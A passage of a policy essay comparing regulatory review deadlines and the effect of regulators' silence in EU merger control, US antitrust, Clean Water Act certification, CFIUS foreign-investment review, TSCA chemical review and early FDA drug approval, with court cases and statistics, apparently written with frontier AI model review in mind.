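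These figures cover only some of the in-depth reviews. Dechert counted 16 significant investigations in 2025, while the agencies issued 41 second requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Akin's *Agency Time Report Volume 6*. The agencies had published press releases on the outcomes of 14 of those. Reviews that end without an agency press release could be shorter. But Akin also tracks investigations that only the companies have disclosed, and its *Agency Time Report Vol 5* (2026) found that even the faster reviews of late 2025 took about eight months.

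A long review can end a deal before the regulator decides. Alcon, an eye-care company, announced in March 2025 that it would buy LENSAR, which makes lasers for cataract surgery. The companies abandoned the deal almost a year later, and Alcon blamed "the delay and associated costs" of the FTC's review. The law firm McDermott's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot Archives* adds that the FTC appeared ready to sue, so delay was probably not the only reason. The companies were also close to their contract's outside date of April 23, 2026, after which a party can usually walk away.

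### The European clock

The EU Merger Regulation, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2004), forbids companies to complete a large merger until the European Commission has cleared it or missed its deadline. In the first phase, the Commission decides whether it has serious doubts about the deal's effect on competition. If it does, it opens a second, in-depth phase. The limits are in working days:

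| Phase | Ordinary limit | If the companies offer remedies | Further extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 days | 35 days | none |
| Second | 90 days | 105 days, unless they offer them before day 55 | up to 20 days, only if the companies ask or agree |

The first phase also lasts 35 working days if a member state asks to take over the case. With all possible extensions, the two phases add up to 160 working days, or 32 weeks if there are no holidays. The first phase starts on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification.

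An information request does not by itself stop the Commission's clock. The Commission normally sends a simple request with a deadline. If a company misses the deadline or answers incorrectly, the Commission can demand the information by formal decision under Article 11(3). Article 10(4) then pauses the clock if one of the companies was responsible for the problem. A company that answers every request fully and on time should lose no days, whereas an American second request extends the wait however well the companies respond.

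If the Commission misses its deadline in either phase, Article 10(6) treats the deal as approved. This is more valuable to the companies than silence from the American agencies, because it counts as a clearance and national authorities may not apply their own competition law to the deal. It also comes without conditions, so the Commission can no longer require, say, the sale of a factory. The Commission can revoke a clearance that rests on incorrect information, but that power covers a decision it "has taken", so it is unclear whether it could revoke a clearance that resulted from silence.

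Under the Regulation, the Commission's silence has a different effect when the question is who should review a deal. If a member state asks to take over a case and the Commission does not respond in time, despite a reminder, the case can go to that state by default. The Commission also accepts by default if it does not respond when member states ask it to take a case that would otherwise be theirs.

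### Omya v Commission

Omya, a Swiss company, challenged the Commission's use of the pause in *Omya v Commission* (2009), decided by the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance. Omya sold calcium carbonate, a mineral that paper manufacturers use as a filler and coating. In January 2005 it agreed to buy several European plants from J.M. Huber. Finland's competition authority asked the Commission to review the deal, and the Commission opened proceedings in September. The Commission built a database of the main suppliers' shipments from 2002 to 2004 for a statistical study of how easily customers could switch between products.

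Omya missed the deadline for answering one request, and on December 9 the Commission paused the clock. Omya sent its last answers on January 3, 2006. On January 12 the Commission confirmed that the data were complete and that its deadline for a decision was March 31. The next day it told Omya that it intended to clear the deal without raising formal objections.

Some member states and competitors had concerns, however. National officials challenged the Commission's analysis at a meeting on February 22, and the Commission began to question Omya about inconsistencies in the January data. On March 3 it proposed a voluntary extension of 20 working days and said it could otherwise stop the clock. Omya refused. On March 8 the Commission issued a formal decision with 4 general and 119 specific questions. Because the January data were partly wrong, the Commission treated the clock as stopped since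 December 8.

The backdating gained the Commission more time than the pause did. Omya answered on March 21. If the clock had stopped on March 8, the Commission would then have had about three weeks left. By backdating the pause to December, it recovered the nine weeks it had used since January 4 and had about twelve left. The Commission sent Omya formal objections on May 2 and cleared the deal on July 19, this time with conditions.

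Omya asked the court to annul the March 8 decision. If that decision was invalid, then arguably the deadline had passed on March 31 and the deal had been deemed approved without conditions. Omya also asked the court to rule on the effects of an annulment, but the court held that it had no jurisdiction to do so.

The court then held that the Commission may demand information under Article 11 only if it considers that it lacks something it needs to decide the case. The court judges that need by what the Commission could reasonably have thought when it made the request, so it does not matter if the information later proves useless. The Commission may demand a correction if the errors could significantly affect its assessment. Omya wanted the court to apply these conditions strictly because a pause has serious consequences. The court declined because speed had to be reconciled with a careful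 review. It also did not consider the length of the pause disproportionate, since it lasts only until the company supplies the information.

Omya's consultants argued that the errors made little difference. But by their own figures, removing the suspect data changed the average shipping distance by 13% for trucks and 28% for ships. A second report showed price differences of more than 10% for some plants and products. The court found that Omya had not shown these differences to be harmless.

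Omya's better argument was that the Commission had used the errors as a pretext to gain time for the new objections. The sequence of events supports that suspicion, and one official had searched the data systematically for mistakes. But the court required "objective, relevant and consistent" evidence of an improper purpose, and an improper motive would not have invalidated the decision if the main aim was legitimate. Internal emails helped the Commission. One referred to "serious inconsistencies" that needed correcting, and another explained that the earlier checks had been less detailed. The January letter did not prevent the Commission from rechecking the data, because companies are responsible for the accuracy of their data and the Commission cannot verify everything at once.

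The court dismissed the case in February 2009 and ordered Omya to pay the costs. The result seems fair on the facts, because the errors were real. But the test gives officials a lot of discretion. A large set of data nearly always contains mistakes, so an authority that needs more time has a good chance of finding some. The same would be true of the thousands of test results a frontier developer might submit. Omya also waited almost three years for the ruling, so even a victory would have come too late to save it any time.

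### European reviews in practice

The ordinary limits of 25 and 90 working days add up to 23 weeks, a little over five months. In 2025, deals that went through both phases took 15.5 months on average, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026*. The only such deal to finish in the first quarter of 2026 took 14.1 months. Dechert counts from the announcement, and much of the difference arises before the working-day limits start to run.

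In two deals that the European Commission cleared in the second quarter of 2026, the companies signed in October 2025 and notified the Commission in April. The first phase then took the standard 35 working days, with no further extension. The whole process took about 7.8 months, so the legal period made up only about a fifth of it. Companies need some of the months before notification to prepare their filings, but they also use that time to discuss the deal with officials. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023) calls for an opportunity to hold these talks informally and in strict confidence. A company that skips them risks a finding that its notification is incomplete, which would mean the review period has not started.

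Pauses can also greatly lengthen a review. In December 2019 the Commission opened an in-depth investigation into Hyundai Heavy Industries' planned purchase of Daewoo Shipbuilding, another South Korean shipbuilder, and it prohibited the deal in January 2022. It stopped the clock several times while it waited for information, once for more than a year.

### Limits on delay and evasion

Merging companies usually gain little by answering slowly, because that delays their own deal. The greater danger is that they claim to have answered fully when they have not. In the United States, the agency can ask a court to extend the wait, and it can seek penalties later. Amedisys, a home health company, agreed to pay $1.1 million to settle claims that it had falsely certified its response to the Justice Department's investigation, according to McDermott's *US antitrust M&A activity*. Section 18a also allows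 a civil penalty of $10,000 per day of violation, now more than $50,000 after inflation adjustments. Even that is small relative to a multibillion-dollar deal, and the risk of a lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for giving incorrect information and up to 10% for completing a deal too early. If a company does not answer a formal decision, the Commission can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each working day of delay.

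American agencies must make their second request within the first 30 days, and they need a court order to stop a deal once the second period ends. A company that considers the request too burdensome can petition a senior official who is not directly responsible for the case. Congress added this procedure in 2000 and required it to have reasonable deadlines. But the official works for the agency that made the request, and a company hoping for a settlement may not want to complain.

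The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it can suspend the deadline only if a company is at fault. Companies can challenge a formal decision in court, although *Omya* suggests they will seldom win. Deemed clearance puts more pressure on the Commission, because it could lose a case by miscounting the days. But it applies only after a complete notification, so it gives officials no reason to hurry the talks before notification.

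## Water permits and foreign investment, where applicants withdraw and refile

A reviewer that cannot extend its own deadline can still get more time if the applicant withdraws its filing and submits it again. This starts a new review period, so the reviewer has not formally missed a deadline. The practice is common in two fields in the United States, water quality certification and foreign investment review. The law openly allows it for foreign investment, but courts have spent years deciding whether refiling gives the reviewer more time in water quality cases.

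### A state's one year under the Clean Water Act

A company that needs a federal permit or license for a project that may discharge into navigable waters, such as a dam or a pipeline, must also ask the state for certification under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. The state may grant it, grant it with conditions, refuse it or waive its right to decide. If the state refuses, the federal agency cannot issue the permit or license, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026) explains.

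The state must decide within a reasonable period, which may not exceed one year after it receives the request. Under the text that the courts have interpreted, which GovInfo reproduces, a state that "fails or refuses to act on a request for certification" in that time loses its power to block the project. This is weaker than deemed approval, because the project still needs its federal permit. But the state also loses the power to set conditions, such as a minimum flow of water below a dam, and the federal agency may not impose the same ones.

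New York tried to count the one-year deadline from the date a request was complete, not the date it arrived. In November 2015, the state's environmental agency received a request from Millennium Pipeline, which wanted to build a short gas pipeline to a new power plant. The agency asked for more information, which the company finished supplying at the end of August 2016. The agency then treated the request as complete and refused it on August 30, 2017, within a year of the company's last answer but 21 months after the request arrived.

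The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses pipelines and hydropower dams, found that New York had waived its power. In *New York State Department of Environmental Conservation v. FERC* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York agreed, because the statute's deadline runs from when the state receives a request and the statute does not require the request to be complete. Starting the count only once a request was complete would have let the state postpone the deadline indefinitely.

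New York reasonably worried that a company could submit an application with too little information and let the year run out. The court answered that a state could deny such an application without prejudice, which lets the company apply again, or ask the company to withdraw and resubmit it. Many states were already asking companies to withdraw and resubmit.

### Hoopa Valley and the one-page letters

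Ten months later, the D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019) cast doubt on that practice. The case concerned PacifiCorp's dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. Their license expired in 2006, and PacifiCorp kept them running on annual interim licenses. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and upgrading them was presumably not worth the cost. PacifiCorp proposed to relicense the upper dams and retire the lower ones, and in 2006 it asked both states for certification.

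In 2010 PacifiCorp, the two states, farmers, fishermen, conservation groups and several tribes agreed on a plan to retire the dams by 2020. The agreement called for the states to suspend their reviews in the meantime. It also required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests "as necessary to avoid the certifications being deemed waived". Each year before the deadline, the company sent a one-page letter withdrawing the request and resubmitting it unchanged.

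The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the agreement. In May 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their power. FERC refused in 2014. It called the delay regrettable but reasoned that each letter was a new request with its own one-year deadline, and that neither state had therefore failed to act.

The court reversed FERC in January 2019. Judge David Sentelle reasoned that the statute requires a state to act on a specific request, and that PacifiCorp had never made a new one. Its requests had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade. He called the states' conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness" and held that it was a failure to act, so both states had lost their authority over the project.

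He was also concerned that if two states and a company could renew the one-year period by letter, they could delay FERC's decision on the federal license for as long as they liked. The problem went well beyond the Klamath. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 license applications before FERC were waiting for a state certification, four of them for more than ten years.

FERC had warned that a waiver would achieve nothing, because FERC would then have to deny PacifiCorp's license, the company would have to submit a plan for retiring the dams, and that plan would need new certifications from the same states. The court replied that practical concerns cannot override a statute and that a waiver would at least give the tribe and FERC a place in the negotiations. The plan to remove the dams still went ahead, and FERC approved the removal of four of them in November 2022. The work was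 finished in 2024.

PacifiCorp had little reason to object to the delay, because it could keep selling power under its annual licenses without paying for improvements. The delay also let the states avoid a difficult decision. Only an outsider had a reason to enforce the deadline, and the tribe needed almost seven years to do it. If the applicant and the reviewer can agree to set a deadline aside, it does not protect anyone else affected by the delay.

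### How far the ruling reaches

The court did not decide whether a company may withdraw its request and send a wholly new one, or how different the second request must be to start another one-year review period. It also dismissed the New York court's suggestion about resubmission as not central to that ruling. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on December 9, 2019 (Troutman, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*).

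FERC, which had defended the practice, now began to find that states had waived their power. The developers of the Constitution Pipeline, a planned gas line into New York, had withdrawn and resubmitted their request twice at the state's suggestion. New York refused it in April 2016, shortly before the third year ended. In August 2019 FERC relied on *Hoopa Valley* to decide that New York had waived its power, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The refusal no longer blocked the pipeline, but the developers abandoned the project in February 2020.

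Other courts have since limited the ruling. In *North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality v. FERC* (2021), a company seeking a license for a small dam on the Haw River had withdrawn and resubmitted its request, and the state granted certification more than two years after the first request. FERC found that the state had coordinated the resubmissions to avoid the deadline. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, disagreed. It concluded from the evidence that the company had chosen to resubmit while the state kept working on the request, and it held that a state does not waive its power just by accepting a resubmission. The court also suggested, without deciding, that a state might "act" in time by taking significant and meaningful steps within the year, even if it had not reached a final decision.

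The federal appeals court in San Francisco took a similar view of several California hydropower projects in 2022. Without a written agreement like PacifiCorp's, the result may depend on which side first proposed the resubmission. That is awkward for a court to investigate, because an official may be able to prompt a resubmission just by reminding the company that its year is nearly over.

A simpler way for states to get more time is to refuse a request before the year ends and let the applicant file again, which starts a new year. California twice refused requests for two dams on the Tuolumne River without prejudice, each time just before the year ended, and did not rule on whether the dams would meet its water standards. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was not a waiver, because a state that refuses a request has acted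 on it. For a company that only wants its permit, such a refusal is hardly better than the Klamath letters, but the company can at least challenge it.

### The rule in force and its replacement

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its rules for these reviews repeatedly. In 2020 it prohibited states from asking applicants to withdraw their requests. The current rule took effect on November 27, 2023, according to EPA's *CWA Section 401 Regulatory Requirements*. It dropped the prohibition, and EPA declined to say whether resubmission is lawful. The state and the federal agency may agree on a review period of up to a year; otherwise, the state has six months. Under the text of the 2023 rule published by the compliance firm J. J. Keller (2024), if the state misses its deadline, the federal agency must promptly tell the state and the applicant in writing. The applicant can use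 this notice to prove that it no longer needs the state's permission.

On December 2, 2026, EPA announced a rule that will again bar states and tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit requests, as the 2020 rule did. Every request will need the same information to start a review (EPA, 2026). Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the 2023 rule will apply until at least the end of January.

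The single checklist deals with the problem in the Millennium case more fairly than either side's argument did. The applicant has to supply the listed items before the year begins, but the state cannot keep adding to the list. The ban on asking applicants to withdraw and refile is less likely to work, because a company that expects a refusal can offer to refile without being asked, and a state can still refuse without prejudice. States that would once have asked for another year may refuse more often.

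Congress then changed the statute itself. The day after the announcement, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill* calls the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades. Breakthrough Journal's *The Unmistakable Need for BAAJA’s Clean Water Act 401 Reform*, which supports the bill, explains that the act narrows what states may consider under section 401 and makes refusals harder to justify. The EPA may have to revise its rule, which it wrote for the old text.

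The Act also sets deadlines for federal environmental reviews, one year for a short assessment and two for a full impact statement. According to *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, an extension requires the approval of the project's sponsor, who can also go to court over a missed deadline. But a sponsor that expects an unfavorable decision at the deadline has the same reason to agree to an extension as a company that resubmits its request to a state.

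### The foreign investment clock

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and some smaller investments for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Defense, State, Commerce and Justice departments. The committee can clear a deal or negotiate conditions with the companies, but only the President can prohibit it.

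Under 50 U.S.C. 4565, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has 45 days for a review. If it still has concerns, it has another 45 days for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide. A case that uses all of this time lasts 120 days, and most contested cases reach the end of the investigation on day 90.

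The first 45 days begin when the committee accepts the companies' notice as complete. The 2024 Senate bill would have used the same starting point for frontier models. Companies normally send a draft first and revise it after officials comment. Congress tried to limit this stage in 2018 by requiring the committee to comment on a draft or accept a formal notice within ten business days if the companies concede that it has jurisdiction. But comments satisfy that requirement, so a company can receive several rounds of them before the 45 days begin.

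The clock keeps running when the committee asks the companies a question. They have three business days to answer, unless officials agree to allow more. If they are late, the committee may reject the notice, in which case they have to file again. Since December 2024, the committee has also been able to give them as few as three business days to reply to conditions it proposes. The clock does pause if Congress fails to fund the government, as happened for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

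The committee's silence does not clear a deal. The statute requires it to finish each stage on time but sets no consequence for missing a deadline. Companies are safe from a later order only if the committee tells them in writing that it has finished, or the President announces that he will not act. Most deals can legally close without clearance, but few buyers would take the risk. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon in March 2012 and notified the committee afterward. President Obama ordered it to sell them that September.

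The committee seldom has to test the legal effect of missing a deadline, because companies withdraw their notices and refile when time is running out. They need the committee's permission to withdraw, and it can set a date for the new filing and impose protective measures until then. The committee received 233 notices in 2023, according to its annual report. Companies withdrew 57 and refiled 43 of those. They abandoned the other 14 deals, nine over national security concerns and five for commercial reasons. In 2022, they refiled 68 of 286 notices. Over the two years, companies refiled about one notice in five, even though Congress had lengthened the review from 30 days to 45 in 2018.

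Some of these refilings are harmless. The companies and officials may be a week away from agreeing on who will have access to a factory's data, for example, and a new 45-day review gives them time to finish. The committee can also clear the second notice before the 45 days are up. The figures do not distinguish such cases from ones in which the committee wasn't ready to decide.

### Nippon Steel and the 2024 election

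In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. U.S. Steel is based in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, a state that both parties needed to win in the presidential election of November 5, 2024. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale. President Biden said in March 2024 that the company should remain American-owned, and Donald Trump, then a candidate, promised to block the deal.

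On August 31 the committee told the companies in a letter that the sale posed a risk to national security because it could reduce the domestic supply of steel. Its 90 days were due to end on September 23. If it had referred the case to Biden that day, he would have had to decide by October 8, four weeks before the election. The press reported in early September that he was preparing to block the sale.

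The companies asked to withdraw and refile, and the committee agreed. Reuters reported on September 17 that the committee wanted more time to study the deal and talk to the companies. The new 90-day period ran until December 23, seven weeks after the vote.

| Date | Without the refiling | With the refiling |
|---|---|---|
| End of the committee's 90 days | September 23 | December 23 |
| Last day for the President's decision | October 8 | January 7 |
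| Election | four weeks later | nine weeks earlier |

The committee failed to reach a consensus and referred the case to Biden on December 23. He prohibited the sale on January 3, 2025. The companies sued, alleging that he had decided the matter for political reasons long before the review ended. Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the sale in June, subject to a security agreement and a "golden share" that gives the American government a veto over certain decisions. The deal closed on June 18, a year and a half after the companies announced it.

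The refiling let the White House avoid announcing a decision during the campaign, whereas a fixed deadline would ordinarily have forced a decision in October. Neither the statute nor the committee's rules required anyone to justify the new 90 days publicly. This does not prove that officials wanted the refiling because of the election. They may have needed the time, and the committee was still divided three months later.

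Refiling was worth the delay for the companies, even though it did not change Biden's mind. It kept the deal pending into January, and litigation and an extension of the deadline for abandoning the deal then kept it open until a different President could reconsider. Nobody could have counted on that in September 2024, especially since both candidates opposed the sale.

### Why an applicant gives up its own deadline

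A company refiles when it expects the reviewer to refuse at the deadline. Nippon Steel had to choose between a probable prohibition in the autumn and another three months to offer concessions. It would also have owed U.S. Steel $565 million if regulators had stopped the purchase. Even a small chance of approval can justify a long wait for a company in that position.

An official can prompt a company to withdraw and refile without threatening it, by truthfully saying that the committee still has concerns and that the review period ends on Friday. The company then makes the request, which appears in the record as voluntary. Each refiling adds up to 90 days before the case has to go to the President, and the law does not limit the number of refilings. A second refiling by Nippon Steel in December would have moved the committee's deadline to March 2025, two months into the next presidency.

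How much a company can ask for in return for refiling depends on what happens if it refuses. Merging companies that decline a timing agreement can force an American antitrust agency to go to court or let the merger close. CFIUS can send a case to the President without going to court, and the statute exempts his decision from judicial review, though companies can still challenge the procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. But the ruling came almost two years after President Obama ordered Ralls to sell its wind farms, and it did not give them back.

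An applicant for a water certification is in a somewhat stronger position, at least since *Hoopa Valley*. If the state doesn't act within the year, the applicant no longer needs its consent, so a state that is not ready to decide has to refuse and give reasons that a court can review. But a company with years of construction ahead may prefer another year of talks to a refusal and a lawsuit.

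## Chemicals, where Congress reversed the effect of silence

Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. Until June 2016, it could go ahead after 90 days if EPA had done nothing. Congress then reversed the default, and companies now have to wait until EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk. The review period stayed at 90 days, so the program allows a rare before-and-after comparison, though an imperfect one because the same amendments also made the safety standard stricter.

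### The law before 2016

Under the original 1976 law, EPA had to act within the 90-day review period to stop or restrict a new chemical. If it lacked the data to judge the risk, it could propose an order limiting production until the company supplied the data. But the company could keep the order from taking effect by filing objections within 30 days, as the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Manufacturing and processing notices* show. EPA then generally needed an injunction from a federal court.

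Before the amendments, EPA made formal risk determinations on about 20% of submissions, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. EPA "dropped" the other 80% from review, and the companies could sell those chemicals. Staff normally screened a notice before dropping it, but EPA made no finding that the chemical was safe. Only certain notices, such as those for significant new uses of a chemical, required EPA to publish its reasons for not acting, and a company could start production even if EPA never published them.

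### A finding or a refund

The amended section 5 gives EPA three broad choices. If it finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start at once, even on day 40 of the review. If EPA has too little information, or finds that the chemical may present such a risk, it must issue an order, and the company may start only on that order's terms, which can require tests first. If EPA finds that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban it. EPA may not weigh costs in making any of these findings, and a company can no longer block an order by objecting.

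If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee. Under the statute, as reproduced in EPA's *15 USC Ch. 53 Toxic Substances Control* (2016), EPA "shall not be relieved of" its duty to decide, and the company must keep waiting. EPA may keep the fee if it certifies that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the review.

The refund is a weak sanction. EPA set the fee at $37,000 for most companies in 2024, while producers commit hundreds of millions of dollars to plants and contracts expecting EPA to decide on time, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page from the industry's main trade group. A refund also takes money from an office that blames its delays on a lack of money. Congress has authorized the fee only until December 11, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee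 Authority* (2026).

### Suspending the 90 days

EPA can extend the review period by up to 90 days in total for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and a court can review them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that EPA had used this power only once since 2016, because of a government shutdown. EPA relies instead on a regulation that lets a company suspend the review period for a specified time. These suspensions happen without published reasons, and a company can agree to one after another.

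Suppose EPA asks for more data on day 80 and the company suspends the review period for 150 days. If EPA decides five days after the suspension ends, the company has waited 235 days, but only 85 days of the review period have passed, so EPA has met its deadline and owes no refund. EPA is almost never late by this count. It told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all cases. When it checked six years of its own reviews, it found only 22 determinations made after the deadline, 20 of them no more than a week late. It attributed all 22 to data entry errors.

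A company gains little by refusing to suspend the review period, because it cannot start production on day 91 anyway. If it refuses, EPA might also decide on the information it has. If that is too little, the company will get an order, which might bar production until it completes expensive tests. A company close to agreeing on the terms of an order has a further reason to allow a few more weeks.

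Before 2016, companies could also suspend the review period, but doing so meant giving up a right to start production if EPA did nothing. Now they mainly give up the refund and the chance to sue EPA for a decision.

### Reviews finished within 90 days

GAO measured how long companies actually waited. It used EPA's data on pre-manufacture notices, the standard filing for a new chemical, and counted calendar days from receipt to completion. Suspensions therefore count as part of the review. It grouped the reviews by the calendar year in which EPA completed them:

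| Year | Determinations | Allowed without restrictions | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 12% | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 27% | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 82% | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 55% | 8% | 70% |
| 2021 | 85 | 42% | 6% | 71% |
| 2022, to May 16 | 20 | 20% | 0% | 90% |

GAO reported that EPA typically completed less than 10% of reviews within the deadline. It reported 66% for the second half of 2016, but that figure covers only the first six months under the new law, when no review begun under it could yet have taken much longer. The later percentages probably understate the delay, since they leave out reviews EPA had not finished. In May 2022, EPA was still reviewing 10% of the notices it received in 2018.

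### The backlog since 2025

On April 1, 2025, EPA had 427 notices under review, according to its statistics. Of these, 136 were waiting on the company, 55 for more information and 81 for a signature on an order. A company may withhold its signature because it dislikes the order's terms, so a delay in signing is not necessarily the company's fault. EPA also had 137 applications for exemptions from the full review, for a total of 564 cases.

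The total has hardly changed since. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives a backlog of 584 submissions in January 2026 and 571 on June 1. These counts probably also include exemption applications. The American Chemistry Council counted 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 416 of them for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year. Its *New Chemicals Analysis* (2026) gave the same one-year figure in January, so the council may not have updated it.

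The law firm Bergeson & Campbell found that EPA completed 135 cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before. The firm saw a promising sign in EPA's 18 determinations on notices received in fiscal year 2025, which took less than six months on average. But a case received and decided within one fiscal year cannot take more than 12 months, so this average excludes any case that took longer.

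### What the new default changed

In June 2022, the EPA division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors. Under the old law, many of the chemicals they could not get to would have gone on sale after 90 days, but under the new law those chemicals wait until the agency reviews them. A staff shortage therefore now delays companies, whereas before it might have exposed the public to chemicals that nobody had properly examined.

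The default also created much of the extra work. EPA says its workload grew about fivefold because it now has to make a finding on every notice instead of one in five. That somewhat overstates the increase, since EPA had also screened the chemicals it dropped. But the staff did not grow as much as the workload. EPA's budget request for its chemicals program rose by only about a third between fiscal years 2016 and 2022. The wider chemicals office had 305 full-time staff in 2022, but EPA estimated it needed 374.

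The default stayed the same after 2016, so it cannot explain why the results varied so much. In October 2020, a reorganization moved about 15% of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to other work, and determinations fell from 237 in 2020 to 85 in 2021. Staffing was probably not the only cause, because EPA also changed its policy in 2021 and became less willing to clear chemicals without an order. Management may also matter, since GAO found in a January 2025 follow-up that the division did not follow most key practices for managing the program.

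Richard Engler of Bergeson & Campbell, who testified in the Senate for a chemical industry coalition in March 2026, denied that missing data caused the delays. He blamed ambiguous terms in the 2016 law's standard, such as "may present unreasonable risk", which in his view have led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said at the same hearing that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation* (2026).

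The GAO figures partly support Engler. In 2019, EPA cleared most chemicals without restrictions and finished more reviews on time than in any other full year. But 86% of that year's reviews were still late. Fewer reviews took more than 180 days in 2017, when EPA restricted nearly nine in ten chemicals, than in 2019. A more lenient standard would probably save some time, but not enough to bring most reviews within 90 days.

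Exemptions for small volumes offer a partial comparison. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a 30-day review. Until January 2025, EPA's regulations treated such an application as approved if EPA took no action in time, so deemed approval continued for these exemptions for more than eight years after Congress abolished it for ordinary notices. From fiscal year 2021 to 2024, EPA completed 94 reviews for every 100 exemption applications it received, but only 81 for every 100 ordinary notices. It also denied 217 exemptions, but barred production, at least until further testing, in only 14 ordinary cases.

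One would expect this pattern if deemed approval pushes a reviewer to decide sooner and to refuse when in doubt. But exemption reviews are also simpler, and a denial does less harm because the company can still file an ordinary notice. In 2021 EPA announced that it would generally deny exemptions for PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, which accounts for some of the refusals.

### Delay and safety

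EPA seldom uses its stronger position to keep a chemical off the market. Between June 2016 and April 2025, it allowed 777 notices without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and issued 23 orders barring production. A federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders because they concerned a manufacturing process that was decades old. Companies withdrew another 466 notices. EPA's figures do not include their reasons, but some may have given up after a long wait and others may have expected a refusal.

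Industry groups told GAO that slow reviews can be unsafe because new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, and delay prolongs people's exposure to the older ones. Manufacturers also said that delays favor existing chemicals over new competitors. An environmental health group replied that companies could speed up reviews by submitting complete information at the start. It also thought speed was the wrong measure, because the law is meant to ensure a thorough evaluation before a chemical goes on sale. GAO did not test whether the new default has reduced harm. The outcome figures cannot show this either, because they do not distinguish restrictions that prevented injuries from restrictions on risks that never existed.

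The American Chemistry Council also points to a sharp fall in submissions after 2016, which it links to uncertainty about review times. EPA counted 450 valid notices in fiscal year 2017, 413 in 2018 and 202 in 2019. The larger drop came as EPA raised the fee from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018. Some companies may have hurried to file before the increase, and others may have decided that a minor product was no longer worth the cost.

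### Proposals to change section 5

Congress has not changed section 5 since 2016. House Republicans released a discussion draft in January 2026, and Senate Republicans released another in February. Marrapese (2026) explains in *Proposed TSCA Amendments* that the House draft would revise several parts of the law, while the Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals. The New Lede reports in *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* that the Senate draft would relax the wording of the risk standard and sort chemicals into tiers for faster approval, but does not give a deadline for each tier. The draft would also exempt some chemicals, including any that are even marginally less toxic than one already on the market.

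Freedhoff objected that some chemicals would reach the market without an EPA review, which would partly restore the system in place before 2016. In The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*, Suhani Chitalia of the Environmental Defense Fund criticized the draft for narrowing the uses of a chemical that EPA may consider. Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached.

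EPA has meanwhile changed its own rules. The December 2024 regulation that ended deemed approval for small volumes also specifies more clearly what a company must submit, which could reduce how many assessments EPA has to redo. Environmental groups are challenging the regulation in the federal appeals court in San Francisco. EPA has also moved some of its research staff to the chemicals office to help with the backlog.

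A spokesman for the semiconductor industry asked the Senate for "defined timelines", which section 5 has had since 1976. Companies would gain more from a limit on suspensions, or from a rule requiring EPA to publish how long each one lasts. Neither change would allow an unreviewed chemical onto the market, but a limit on suspensions could lead EPA to issue more restrictive orders when it runs out of time.

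## Drug review, where deadlines changed decisions

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object or extend the deadline within the 60 days set by the 1938 drug law. Congress changed the law that year, and companies have since needed the FDA's explicit approval. Congress made a similar change for chemicals in 2016.

The thalidomide case shows how an official could get around the old default. Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer assigned to the application, thought the safety data inadequate and declared the filing incomplete. Each time the company sent more material, a new 60-day period began, and she asked for more. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its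 application in March 1962. *Certified Safe* credits Kelsey with rejecting the application, but she kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly restarting the 60-day period, without ever formally rejecting it.

### Silence starts a trial but not a sale

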